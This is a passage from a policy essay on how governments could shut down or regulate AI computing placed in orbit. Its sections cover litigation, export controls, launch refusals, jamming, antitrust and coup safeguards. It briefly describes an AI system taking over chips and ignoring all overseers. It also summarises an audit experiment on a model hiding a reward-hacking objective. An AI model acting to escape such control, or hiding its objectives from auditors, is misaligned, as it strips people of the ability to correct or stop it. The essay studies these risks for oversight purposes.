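- **Defence.** The company would have to protect its staff, factories and satellites from a determined state. SpaceX has no army to keep police out of Starbase, and its satellites carry no weapons to stop a missile.

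## What governments can enforce once the hardware is in orbit

American police could occupy Starbase, but they could not enter a satellite in orbit. Leicht argues that physical access to data centres helps keep AI subject to political control, because a data centre, unlike software, stays in one place. He thinks that if the chips go to orbit, governments will lose most of their ability to stop AI systems that are already running.

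Leicht describes two emergencies. In one, a developer believes it is close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and stops responding to the government. In the other, an AI system takes over the chips and stops responding to anyone, including the company. Soldiers could end either emergency at a data centre in Texas. Leicht fears that if the chips were in orbit, a government could only go to court or shoot down the satellites, and so might ignore a real danger or destroy valuable infrastructure over a minor one.

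Even without a built-in shutdown mechanism, a government has more options than those two, especially against a company that still controls its own satellites.

### Orders, fines and seizures

Within hours of an application, an American judge can order a company to switch off its satellites. If the executives refuse, the judge can fine them for each day of delay or jail them until they comply. The judge can also appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs the company for the court and could tell its engineers to send the shutdown command. This works unless the engineers also refuse, have left the country or can no longer control the satellites.

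Police could also seize the control room. A satellite acts on any command encrypted with the right keys, so a government that had the keys and a few cooperative engineers could control the satellites as the company does. A company that expected a raid might keep a second control room abroad, or program its satellites to work for long periods without instructions. Nobody has tried to take over a constellation from an operator that resisted.

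A court on Earth can change who controls a satellite without physical access to it, which partly answers JURIST's objection that such a court cannot seize a server in orbit. The satellite telephone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 after spending about $5 billion on its network. In 2000 a New York bankruptcy court approved its sale for $25 million, and the new owners took control of more than 60 satellites. The transfer was easier because the sellers wanted to sell.

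Fines are slower, because an agency has to investigate and the company can appeal. Seizing its property on Earth would hurt the company more, but an American president usually needs a court order or a statute to do that. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it.

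Officials can cancel contracts or restrict exports without going to court first. The US government did both to Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop those too, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though the second treated it as essential.

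Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts disagreed:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
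|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had first justified the designation by claiming that Anthropic could still access Claude through a back door after installing it on national-security systems. It later backed away from that claim, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access.

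The Washington court interpreted a broader statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product, whatever the motive. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The supply chain risk designation also does not stop private customers from using Claude for other work.

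The government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's suit on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

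The Pentagon acted within days, while Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling from the California court. But the pressure failed to make Anthropic drop either restriction. Cancelling contracts punishes a company without forcing it to do anything, and it works best when the government can replace the company. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers, but it would have trouble replacing SpaceX.

Orbital computing would also give the supplier more control than Anthropic had over the Pentagon's version of Claude, which ran where Anthropic could not watch or alter it. If an agency rented computing on Starmind, SpaceX would still own and operate the hardware.

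### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone, and it did so that night.

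The government was concerned that users could bypass safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of export-control powers of its kind.

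The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some users in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to MeriTalk. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. So the dispute ended in a negotiated settlement, which Bove (2026) calls a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

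This is the best recent evidence that governments don't need physical access to stop an AI system. Officials took a leading model off the market in a day with a letter, which would have worked equally well if the chips had been in orbit. But Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a company refused. It also shows how blunt export controls can be, because an order about foreigners cut off every American customer too.

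### Radio licences and ground stations

The FCC can revoke a satellite operator's radio licence, but normally only after letting the company contest the decision, which can take months. In a war or a declared national emergency, the president can close radio stations or take control of them much faster. Starmind would be unusually resistant to these measures because its satellites would use radio only as a backup to lasers. Revoking its licence would leave the chips running and make a satellite with a broken laser harder to control.

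Starlink's licence would matter more, since Starlink would carry Starmind's traffic to the ground by radio. Suspending that licence would cut Starmind off from many of its customers at once. It would also cut off the households, ships, aircraft and parts of the American armed forces that rely on Starlink.

A more selective government could close the ground stations where satellite traffic joins the internet. Police could do this in a day. Leicht thinks closing them would reduce traffic for a while but give the government little lasting control, because the operator could use backup stations or build new ones. Satellites with laser links can also pass traffic to one another until it reaches a station in another country, so the American government might need help from other governments.

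Cutting the satellites' links to Earth would not stop their chips. An orbital chatbot service would lose its customers and revenue, but an AI system designing better AI systems could continue with the data it already had, at least until it needed something from Earth. Control of the links helps least in this emergency, which is one of the two that worry Leicht most.

### Refusing further launches

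An orbital data centre needs constant replacement, so its owner needs permission to keep launching. American law allows the transport secretary, whose department includes the FAA, to halt a launch immediately if it threatens public safety, national security or foreign policy. The FAA could also block Starmind satellites without grounding the SpaceX rockets that the government depends on to carry astronauts and military payloads.

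Suppose a company puts 10 gigawatts of computing into orbit in five yearly batches of 2 gigawatts. Each satellite lasts five years, and 9% of the working chips fail every year, which is Forethought's estimate. The government then refuses all further launches. After $t$ whole years, the capacity still working, in gigawatts, is

$$W(t) = 2\sum_{a=t}^{4} 0.91^{a}$$

where $a$ is the age of each surviving batch in years. When $t$ reaches 5, no batches are left.

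| Years since the last launch | Working capacity | Share of the starting capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 GW | 100% |
| 1 | 6.4 GW | 76% |
| 2 | 4.5 GW | 54% |
| 3 | 2.9 GW | 34% |
| 4 | 1.4 GW | 16% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

Launching continuously instead of in yearly batches gives slightly lower figures, about 8.0 gigawatts at first and 4.3 after two years.

Two years after the refusal, the company would still have more than half its capacity, so refusal would work far too slowly in an emergency. In Davidson's scenario where a company outgrows the rest of the world, it needs a lead of only six months.

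A refusal would be much more effective in a long dispute over taxes or safety rules. At Forethought's median estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, the company's 10 gigawatts of hardware would have cost $350 billion. The company would know that it could not replace any of this hardware, so both it and its lenders would have good reason to push for an early settlement.

Most of the decline comes from satellites reaching the end of their lives. Chip failures alone would remove only 17% of the capacity in two years. A company that feared a refusal could therefore build satellites to last ten years, which would leave it with 6.9 gigawatts after two years. Those satellites would need more durable thrusters, since Starlink's thrusters are rated for five years.

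### Countries that have neither the company nor the launch site

Most governments could not use most of these methods, because the company's executives, control rooms and launch pads are in another country. Their leverage depends largely on what the company would lose in their territory. Starlink's disputes with Brazil and Iran show how much that leverage varies.

In 2024 the Brazilian Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes was in a dispute with X, Musk's social network, over its refusal to block certain accounts. When X did not pay its fines, he froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts, on the grounds that Musk controlled both companies. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X. Starlink said it would not do so while its bank accounts were frozen, but on 3 September it agreed to comply.

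Brazil's telecommunications regulator could have cancelled Starlink's licence and seized equipment from its 23 ground stations in the country. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes later transferred about $2 million from Starlink's accounts to cover part of X's fines, then unfroze the rest. Brazil could put this pressure on Starlink without having any authority over its satellites. But Starlink was paying another company's fines, and a government could use the same method to pressure a critic.

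Iran had much less leverage. Starlink began operating there without a licence after the 2022 protests, when the US government relaxed its sanctions to help Iranians get round censorship. Iran complained to the ITU, whose Radio Regulations Board found in 2023 and 2024 that the unauthorised service broke international rules. The board asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for Starlink's frequencies, to have the terminals in Iran disabled. It could not enforce its decision, and the service continued.

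Starlink had no licence in Iran that the government could revoke and no bank accounts there that a court could freeze. Iran could only act against its own residents, and in 2025 it made using Starlink a crime. SpaceX was not defying the US government, which wanted Iranians to have the service. The case is good evidence that a company can ignore a foreign state when its home state supports it, but it does not show whether a company could defy both.

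Orbital data centres could put many countries in Iran's position. Brazil could fine a company that sold Brazilians AI services from orbit. If the company had no Brazilian customers but its AI system damaged Brazilian banks, Brazil could do little except ask the United States to act. The Space Review warns that poorer countries would have no meaningful say over orbital data centres, even if great powers attacked the centres in a war.

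Leicht advises middle powers, rich countries such as Canada or Australia that are not superpowers, to host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI. For now, a company that wants those sites has reason to keep its promises. If it could put new chips in orbit instead, the host country would lose much of its bargaining power. Leicht concludes that countries planning such deals should make them soon.

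### Jamming and hacking

A country can try to block orbital AI services by jamming them, which means transmitting noise on the radio frequencies they use. Jamming is reversible and creates no debris. It is also mostly local. Iran could stop people in Tehran from reaching a satellite, but the satellite's chips would continue to work for users in Turkey.

SpaceX has had mixed success in resisting jamming. It largely overcame Russian jamming in Ukraine in 2022 with software updates. In 2026 Iran combined jamming with false navigation signals and caused Starlink to lose more than 80% of users' data packets, according to Forethought. SpaceX reduced the loss to around 10% in some areas but did not fully restore the service.

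Governments can also attack the computers on the ground that run a satellite network. In 2022 hackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe by exploiting a weakness in the network's ground systems. An orbital data centre would have ground systems too, and Forethought considers them the data centre's weakest point. A missile destroys one satellite, but a successful attack on the ground systems might disable many at once.

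### Anti-satellite weapons

Satellites cannot be hidden or moved into bunkers, and the United States, Russia, China and India have all shown that they can destroy one with a missile. A large constellation is much harder to destroy. Forethought puts the cost of an anti-satellite weapon at tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million per weapon, shooting down the roughly 8,300 Starmind satellites that provide a gigawatt would cost about $166 billion, compared with around $35 billion to build and launch them.

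Destroying a satellite also creates debris that can destroy others. China shot down one of its own satellites in 2007 at an altitude of about 860 kilometres, producing more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, many of which are still in orbit. When Russia did the same at a lower altitude in 2021, the crew of the International Space Station, which included two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. The worst outcome is Kessler syndrome, in which collisions produce debris that causes more collisions, until some orbits become unusable for everyone.

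Armed forces are developing ways to disable satellites without breaking them up, such as microwave weapons and spacecraft that approach their targets. A government could use these against its own country's commercial satellites with less risk to other satellites. But a spacecraft has to manoeuvre to each target, while the operator can launch replacements in batches. Forethought therefore thinks the defender of a large constellation probably has the advantage, although an attacker that invested enough could change that.

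A nuclear explosion in space could disable satellites over a much wider area. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A government that did this today would damage its own satellites along with everyone else's and probably provoke retaliation.

### Whether the threat of destruction deters reckless AI development

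Some writers think that the ability to destroy AI hardware makes the world safer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the general argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A country about to gain overwhelming power through AI would threaten every other country's survival, so its rivals would sabotage its AI project first, by hacking it or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. Since every government knows this, none has good reason to seek such power. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

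Leicht applies similar reasoning to orbit. He worries that one country could launch satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons to destroy them, and could then do as it liked with its AI. Debris from any attack would also make it harder for competitors to launch constellations. If orbital computing succeeds at scale, he thinks other countries may need many anti-satellite weapons on the ground. He thinks the threat of Kessler syndrome would be an effective deterrent because the country with the most satellites would lose the most.

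Leicht defends these weapons cautiously and admits that they are imprecise, can escalate a conflict, and would make satellites harder to insure if they spread. Countries that built enough of them might ruin orbital computing altogether, although he points out that some countries could see this as an advantage. Forethought wants stronger international norms against weapons that destroy satellites, and notes that the United States committed in 2022 not to test missiles of this kind.

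Leicht and Forethought also disagree about who has the military advantage in space. Leicht says attackers do by default, while Forethought says the defender of a large constellation does. Leicht's claim holds for a single satellite, and Forethought's seems right for thousands unless the attacker is willing to fill the orbit with debris. Leicht's form of deterrence therefore depends mainly on a threat to damage everyone's satellites, including those used for forecasting the weather and guiding aircraft.

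Deterrence also requires rivals to recognise the behaviour they want to deter. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a satellite helping to build a dangerous AI system looks much like one answering users' questions. A government could miss the danger or attack a harmless constellation by mistake. Leicht himself doubts whether runaway AI development would be a distinct event that others could identify in time. Destroying the satellites also might not stop that development if frontier training stays on the ground for years, as van Berkel expects.

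The threat to shoot down satellites is even less useful against a private company with a powerful home state. A foreign government that attacked SpaceX's satellites would be attacking American property registered in the United States and would have to expect an American response, whereas Brazil could freeze Starlink's bank accounts without risking a war.

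## Rules on ownership, market access and company conduct

Freezing a company's bank accounts punishes it once a dispute has started. Other proposals would act earlier, by limiting what a rocket company can own, requiring it to serve its competitors or giving outsiders some say in how it behaves. They address the argument's premise that a few companies control access to orbit, or its premise that control of computing gives its owner great power, but none would make a satellite easier to reach.

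### Blocking a merger

Yglesias argued that SpaceX could use its lead in rockets to win in AI, and he wanted the US government to block its merger with xAI. A separate SpaceX would have less reason to put xAI's satellites ahead of Google's. American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, even when the companies sell different things.

The proposal came too late to stop the deal from closing. On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had already acquired xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). Companies usually have to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of a large merger and wait before completing it. Consilium Law notes that an exemption may have applied because Musk controlled both companies, and that neither has confirmed whether it filed. The exemption waives only the notice and waiting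 period, so federal agencies and state attorneys general can still sue to undo a completed merger.

The government doesn't legally have to wait until orbital computing works and somebody has suffered harm, though some of Yglesias's readers thought it should. In 2021 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, bought Grail, which was developing a blood test for many cancers at once. Grail's competitors also needed Illumina's machines, but had no such test on sale. The FTC ordered Illumina to sell Grail, and in December 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that companies still developing the tests could count as a market. The court told the FTC to reconsider Illumina's offer to supply everyone on equal terms, but Illumina gave up and spun Grail off in 2024.

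A case against SpaceX would be harder to win. The companies developing cancer tests had no good substitute for Illumina's machines, whereas AI developers can build data centers on the ground at a similar cost. The FTC would have to persuade a judge that data centers in orbit will soon be much better, and the evidence for that is weak.

### Making launch a common carrier

In Slow Boring, Yglesias wanted Congress to make SpaceX a common carrier if it was too late to block the merger. Common carriers must serve every customer on published, non-discriminatory terms, as telephone companies have long done. Under his proposal, SpaceX could set its own launch prices but could not give Musk's other businesses special access.

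The model is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. American railways had been giving secret rebates to big shippers such as Standard Oil, which could then undersell refiners who paid the full rate. The Act made railways publish their rates, banned them from charging two customers differently for similar service under similar conditions, and created a commission to hear complaints. The Act worked poorly at first because the courts read the commission's powers narrowly, and Congress strengthened it in 1903 and 1906.

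The 1887 rule compares what two customers pay. SpaceX's largest customer would be SpaceX, and what it pays itself is only bookkeeping. Suppose a launch costs SpaceX $100 per kilogram and it charges everyone $500. On Forethought's figures, a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 41,000 tonnes, which gives these costs in billions of dollars:

| One gigawatt in orbit | Outside customer | SpaceX's AI business |
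|---|---|---|
| Launch at the published price | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Launch profit that returns to the same owner | 0 | 16.4 |
| Total cost to the owner, including chips and satellites | 51.4 | 35.0 |
| Cheapest equivalent on the ground | 36.8 | 36.8 |

SpaceX and the outside customer pay the same price, so SpaceX has obeyed the rule. But at that price the outside customer would build on the ground, while SpaceX would build in orbit. Any published price above about $144 per kilogram would have the same effect.

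A regulator would therefore have to look beyond the price. It could ask whether SpaceX's AI business would still choose orbit if it really had to pay $500, a version of what economists call an imputation test. In this example it wouldn't, because the same computing costs $14.6 billion less on the ground. If SpaceX kept launching anyway, that would be evidence of a hidden discount. The regulator would need separate accounts for rockets and AI to show this, and SpaceX could argue for years about how much of Starship's development cost belongs to each launch. A price cap would be simpler, but Yglesias doesn't propose one.

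SpaceX could also discriminate by making other customers wait longer for launches. To detect this, an outsider would have to compare waiting times for SpaceX's own satellites with those for everyone else's, allowing for urgent military and astronaut flights. Britain tried something similar with BT, its former telephone monopoly, which agreed in 2005 to give competitors access to its lines with the same prices, ordering systems and waiting times as its own retail business. Complaints continued, and in 2017 BT agreed to put the network into a legally separate company.

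Common carriage might also discourage investment, since a company that has to share its next rocket on equal terms gains less from building it. Yglesias's version partly answers this objection by leaving prices unregulated. He also points out that Congress relaxed the railway rules in the 1970s, once trucks were competing with trains.

A duty to serve everyone would have another drawback, which he doesn't discuss. A telephone company can't refuse callers it disapproves of, and a rocket company under the same rule couldn't turn away a developer whose AI system it thought dangerous, which would leave that decision entirely to the government.

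### Separating rockets from AI

Congress eventually went further with the railways. Some owned coal mines and could deny wagons to independent mines, so the Hepburn Act of 1906 prohibited railways from carrying most goods that they produced or owned. The Air Mail Act of 1934 similarly forced a company that built aircraft and ran airlines to split into Boeing, United Airlines and a third business. This approach is called structural separation. In orbital computing, it would bar anyone from controlling both a dominant launch company and an AI developer.

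Separation removes the motive for favouritism, so nobody has to audit prices and queues. But the rule would have to cover owners as well as companies, because Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI even when they were separate. The Hepburn Act had a similar gap. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal belonging to a company whose shares the railway owned. The rule would also have to ban exclusive contracts, or SpaceX could sell all its spare launches to one favoured developer.

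The main objection to separation is that engineers who design the rocket, the satellite and the computer together can probably make all three cheaper. Separation could also hurt the competition it is meant to protect, because Blue Origin, SpaceX's most obvious American competitor, wants to launch its own data centres. Congress could spare Blue Origin by applying the rule only to a company with, say, more than half of the launch market.

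Common carriage seems the better first step while orbital computing is unproven, since Congress could easily repeal it if the market never appeared. If SpaceX's lead lasted and computing became much cheaper in orbit than on the ground, the benefits of separation would outweigh its drawbacks, because regulators would struggle to police dealings between SpaceX's own businesses.

### What competition authorities have done about SpaceX

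American authorities have so far mostly approved SpaceX's deals. Neither federal competition agency is known to have challenged its purchase of xAI. In June the FTC cut short its review of Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical, a start-up that makes optical links for AI data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh Optical Technologies*). In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the AI coding company Cursor with regulatory approval (The Next Web, *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*).

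The FCC also affects competition by approving sales of radio spectrum. In May it let EchoStar sell about 65 megahertz to SpaceX for services that connect satellites directly to phones, and it presented the sale as good for competition (FCC, 2026). EchoStar had been required to build a national mobile network, a condition the Justice Department imposed in 2020 to make up for T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint. In July a judge cancelled that requirement at the Justice Department's request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Terminates EchoStar Obligation to Run a Mobile Network After Spectrum Sales* (2026). If a company promised to launch competitors' satellites fairly to win approval for a merger, a court could cancel that promise in the same way.

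The next test may be a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, its main partner in the Terafab chip project. The combined company would be worth about $3.5 trillion. The two companies had not agreed to merge by 3 December, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). The Standard's *Musk's political baggage clouds prospects for SpaceX-Tesla deal* (2026) reports that competition experts see few problems because the companies mostly operate in separate markets. In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), a former Justice Department official said the risk of a challenge was real, even though regulators tend to think mergers along a supply chain make it more efficient.

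Texas could challenge a merger of Tesla and SpaceX. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat who won the election for state attorney general in November, has promised to examine any merger closely and says Musk has had favourable treatment because of his ties to Republicans, according to 金融界's *德州候任总检察长称将严格审查特斯拉与SpaceX的潜在合并交易* (2026). Ehsan (2026) notes in *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* that a 1983 state competition law could let him slow the deal. A later president could also try to undo it. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that this might be the biggest risk to the deal.

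According to *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026), the European Commission would very likely have to approve a merger of SpaceX and Tesla before it closed. Foreign regulators could demand that the combined company license important technology to competitors. The Commission's ruling would be the EU's first major competition decision about SpaceX. Until now the EU has mostly tried to build alternatives to the company. A Politico investigation summarised by Al Bayan describes IRIS², a European satellite network that won't launch until 2029 or 2030, and plans to combine the space businesses of Airbus, Leonardo and Thales.

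The US government is also paying for alternatives. In November the Pentagon signed a conditional commitment to lend $150 million to Rocket Lab, a smaller launch company. Such funding may do more for competition than a lawsuit would, but slowly. SpaceX made nearly 94% of American orbital launches in 2025. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the government probably won't have a replacement for SpaceX on its most important missions for years. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, plan to investigate how the government came to depend on the company.

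Tokos (2026) argues in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* that the agencies that each regulate part of SpaceX's business should form a joint task force, and that policymakers should take anticompetitive behaviour seriously. She doubts that orbital data centres will work but thinks that even promising them increases SpaceX's market power. The promise may well help SpaceX raise money, but competitors lose little if SpaceX keeps them out of orbital data centres that don't work. Her employer, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and says these donors do not influence its findings.

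### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Competition law can spread computing among more owners, but a developer with a modest share could still train a model to serve its chief executive. The report *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards against this. They would limit what owners can do with their computing, so that owning it brings less power.

Developers would publish rules that forbid their AI from helping anyone seize power, train the AI to follow those rules, and write them into contracts with governments. They would also need tight security around any version of the model without those limits, since plotters would use that version. Governments may resist such rules, as the Pentagon resisted Anthropic's limits on its use of Claude.

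Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that trained it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which reports an experiment led by Anthropic, suggests this can work. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. Real plotters would try harder to hide a loyalty, and could show auditors a model without it while running another. An audit is much more useful if the auditor can also check which model is running on the company's chips.

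The report also recommends giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems, so that they are not limited to one small group. Wider access makes a model that finds weaknesses in software more dangerous, but developers could limit that danger by sharing the model with only a few institutions, such as a legislature's technical staff or an outside auditor. The report recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and never let one person command enough AI weapons to stage a coup.

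These are recommendations, and a developer can rewrite its own rules unless a contract or statute prevents it. California has made some internal controls compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe the internal governance that implements it, and follow it. They must describe their approach to outside assessment, but the Act does not require one. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter, except that a report does not go to anyone it accuses. That exception would matter if the chief executive were the plotter. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is trivial for these companies.

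### Shareholders, boards and outside evaluators

Only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, and he controls that vote, according to Fortune (2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, says the provision is uncommon because founders usually rely on their power to replace the board. SpaceX's rules also send most shareholder claims to arbitration and ban class actions. An investor needs 3% of the company to sue on its behalf, a stake worth $54 billion at a valuation of $1.8 trillion.

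All of this is binding, but it favours Musk. Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to Class B shares keeping their extra votes until their owner transfers them. It prefers extra votes that expire after a set time unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them (CII 2026). Congress or the stock exchanges could require both this expiry and a majority of independent directors.

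Defenders of founder control say it lets a company make long, expensive bets such as Starship. Shareholders given more votes might also care more about profit than safety, but they would still have reason to oppose favouritism that cost SpaceX money.

Independent directors may have less power than they appear to. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board had the legal authority to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. In the talks between SpaceX and Tesla, independent committees negotiate without Musk, but SpaceX says any deal needs his approval. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, voted against Musk and two other Tesla directors in December, saying they were too close to him, according to The Business Times' *Tesla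 chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*, but all three won re-election.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could see more than directors who meet a few times a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but that did not commit SpaceX to anything. No law requires the companies to keep these public promises. A company can also end an evaluator's access after a critical report. A contract that guaranteed evaluators access for several years and the right to report problems directly to a regulator would make the arrangement harder to abandon.

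The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has wider support but is no more binding. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

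At SpaceX, Musk would choose most of the directors on the committee. A company also normally picks and pays its own auditor, so it can replace one that finds too many problems. The government could partly address this by making an audit a condition of its contracts, since it could then withhold payment. But Trump has promised to protect Musk from Democratic investigations, so his administration may not require one.

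### Public ownership

The government could also own some or all of the infrastructure. This would remove the private owner but leave all four premises in place. In June 2025, during Trump's quarrel with Musk, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon called for the government to seize SpaceX. His proposal illustrates the main objection, which is that a president who can nationalise a critic's company, or run it afterwards, also has more power over everyone else.

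A public stake can be much smaller. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without taking a seat on its board. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel that June, the government received a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in SpaceX could let the government veto decisions to refuse to launch a competitor, cut off an ally's communications or sell satellites to a foreign owner. But the U.S. Steel share gives its powers to Trump by name while he is president, so it increases his own power as well as limiting the company's.

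Government ownership could carry a greater risk of a coup than private ownership, since a president starts with far more authority than a chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments not to centralise AI development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Public ownership also would not have helped Ukraine in October 2026 if the order to restrict Starlink came from the White House, as some officials said.

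Supporters can reply that voters can remove a president, whereas SpaceX's public shareholders cannot remove Musk. Elections are years apart, though, and a president who controlled most of the country's AI could use it to influence the next one. Public ownership would be accountable only if people outside the president's control could stop a bad order before it did serious harm. At a minimum, that would take:

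- a statute that says what the system is for and forbids its use against political opponents;
- a board whose members the president cannot dismiss at will;
- auditors who report to Congress and can see every order and which models are running;
- customers' right to challenge a refusal of service quickly in court;
- private competitors that stay in business, so that the government never has the only advanced AI.

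Congress imposed some rules of this kind on an earlier generation of satellites. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private company with 15 directors. The president appointed three of them with the Senate's consent, and public shareholders and the telephone companies elected six each. The Act also required the FCC to ensure that every authorised carrier had fair access to the satellites. No president or chief executive could run Comsat alone. But Comsat relayed telephone calls and television, and its directors never had to decide within an hour whether to obey an order to cut off an army's service.

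## Launch licences, remote shutdown and international oversight

Congress decided who would run Comsat before the company existed. SpaceX got permission for Starmind from the FCC, which licenses radio and considered little beyond radio, debris and deadlines.

### What the FCC left out

*Starmind* (Canales, 2026) lists gaps in the FCC's review. The FCC asked for no bond, carried out no environmental review and said it was not its role to judge the commercial prospects of orbital data centres. It also put off deciding whether SpaceX could leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the application, but news reports also describe a narrow review. Neither Canales nor those reports mention any condition on AI safety, on who may control the constellation, or on how anyone could shut the chips down.

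The FCC responded to the astronomers by accepting SpaceX's commitment to coordinate with the National Science Foundation. It did not formally require this coordination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). If SpaceX promised to maintain a shutdown system on the same terms, the FCC would have no licence condition to enforce.

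The FCC took a similar view of Reflect Orbital, which plans to shine sunlight onto the ground with a mirror in space. According to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*, the agency held that its authority covers radio and debris but not what a satellite does with sunlight. A Starmind satellite uses sunlight to run AI, so by that reasoning the AI is also outside the FCC's authority.

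The FCC was less strict about benefits. It counted investment and American leadership in AI in Starmind's favour, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). A later commission could use the same reasoning to count AI hardware that nobody can switch off as a public harm. SpaceX would probably sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and the National Space Society, an advocacy group, warned that any FCC action beyond the limits Congress set would be open to legal challenge.

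Environmental groups make the opposite complaint, that the FCC did less than the law requires. *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (Conley, 2026) quotes an Earthjustice lawyer who says the agency had to consider all the risks. The FCC had recently voted to exempt satellite licensing from environmental review (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). If a court ordered a review, the FCC would have to study pollution, but probably not who could shut down the chips.

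### Who could set conditions

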